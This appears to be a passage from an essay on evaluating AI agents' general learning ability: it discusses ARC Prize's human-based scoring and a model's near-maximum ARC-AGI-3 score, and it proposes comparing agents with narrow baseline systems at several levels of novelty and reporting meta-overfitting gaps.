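ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games depend on ideas that come naturally to people, and it scores agents against human performance. An agent that learned quickly from radio signals, or in a world with unfamiliar physics, would get no credit for it. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for processing what human senses detect. They suggest that across all kinds of complex environments, people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms.

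Measuring agents against humans is still useful, because most people who build robots want them to work in places made for humans. It also gives the score a meaning that a count of actions alone wouldn't have. No alternative is completely neutral, since even Legg and Hutter's ranking can change with the choice of reference machine. A good result on such a test is best read more narrowly, as evidence of competence at the sort of tasks that people can learn, which may be all that the user cares about.

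### The lesson of ARC-AGI-3

A test of adaptation might measure skill at only one kind of puzzle. GPT-6 Astra has reached almost the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 while using fewer actions than a typical successful player. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. This is consistent with its statement at launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

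Because the games are private, developers can hardly prepare a model for the exact games in the test. It is harder to rule out that a model was trained on imitations of them, since outsiders can't inspect all of a commercial model's training data.

There is some evidence that Astra's speed came from broader skills. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it began by writing a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat and a model of the moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. Writing programs and checking predictions are useful far beyond these games. But the extra tools made this a different test from the official one.

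Much of the case for Astra's general competence comes from outside the benchmark. Astra is a general-purpose model, and people can test it directly on many other kinds of work. If a system that could only play grid games had reached the same score, the score would be equally good evidence that it learns such games quickly, but there would be little reason to expect it to learn anything else.

### Better evidence for a specialised agent

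Like that grid-game system, a specialised control agent usually can't be asked to explain a theorem or plan a holiday, so adaptation tests have to provide most of the evidence of its breadth. The most useful improvement to these tests would be to measure how fast both the agent and a narrow system adapt at several levels of novelty, from new goal positions to entirely new families of tasks.

The narrow system could be a program that copies the nearest demonstration, a search that remembers only which actions failed, or an agent trained on one family of tasks. The table shows how many trials two imaginary agents need to reach the same score.

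| What is new | Agent being tested | Narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal position | 3 | 3 |
| Layout | 4 | 5 |
| Combination of known rules | 6 | 20 |
| Task within a known family | 10 | Fails within 25 |

The results for new goals and layouts are little evidence of general learning ability, because the narrow system is almost as fast. The results for new combinations and new tasks are much stronger evidence. Publishing only the result for new goals would have made the agent look faster but given less reason to call it general.

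*METTA* takes a step in this direction by testing its agent on Meta-World's ML1 split and on ML10 and ML45, which hold out entire task families. It compares the agent with other meta-reinforcement learning agents, which helps show which method works best. Adding a deliberately narrow system to the comparison would show how much general learning ability each test requires. In the ML10 and ML45 tests, the agent could see the goal's coordinates and had to work out only what kind of task it faced. If a tester hides the goal at one level of novelty and shows it at another, the results aren't directly comparable, because the agent has different things to discover.

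Hoppmann and Scholz describe another useful comparison, between an agent's errors on its training tasks and on its test tasks after it has had a chance to adapt to each. A large gap is a sign of meta-overfitting, meaning the agent has learned to learn in a way that suits only its training tasks. Researchers could report this gap at each level of novelty, along with network size and the amount of training.

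Researchers should also choose the narrow comparison system before they see the results. They should put real effort into making it fast, because almost any agent will look general next to a system that nobody tried to improve.
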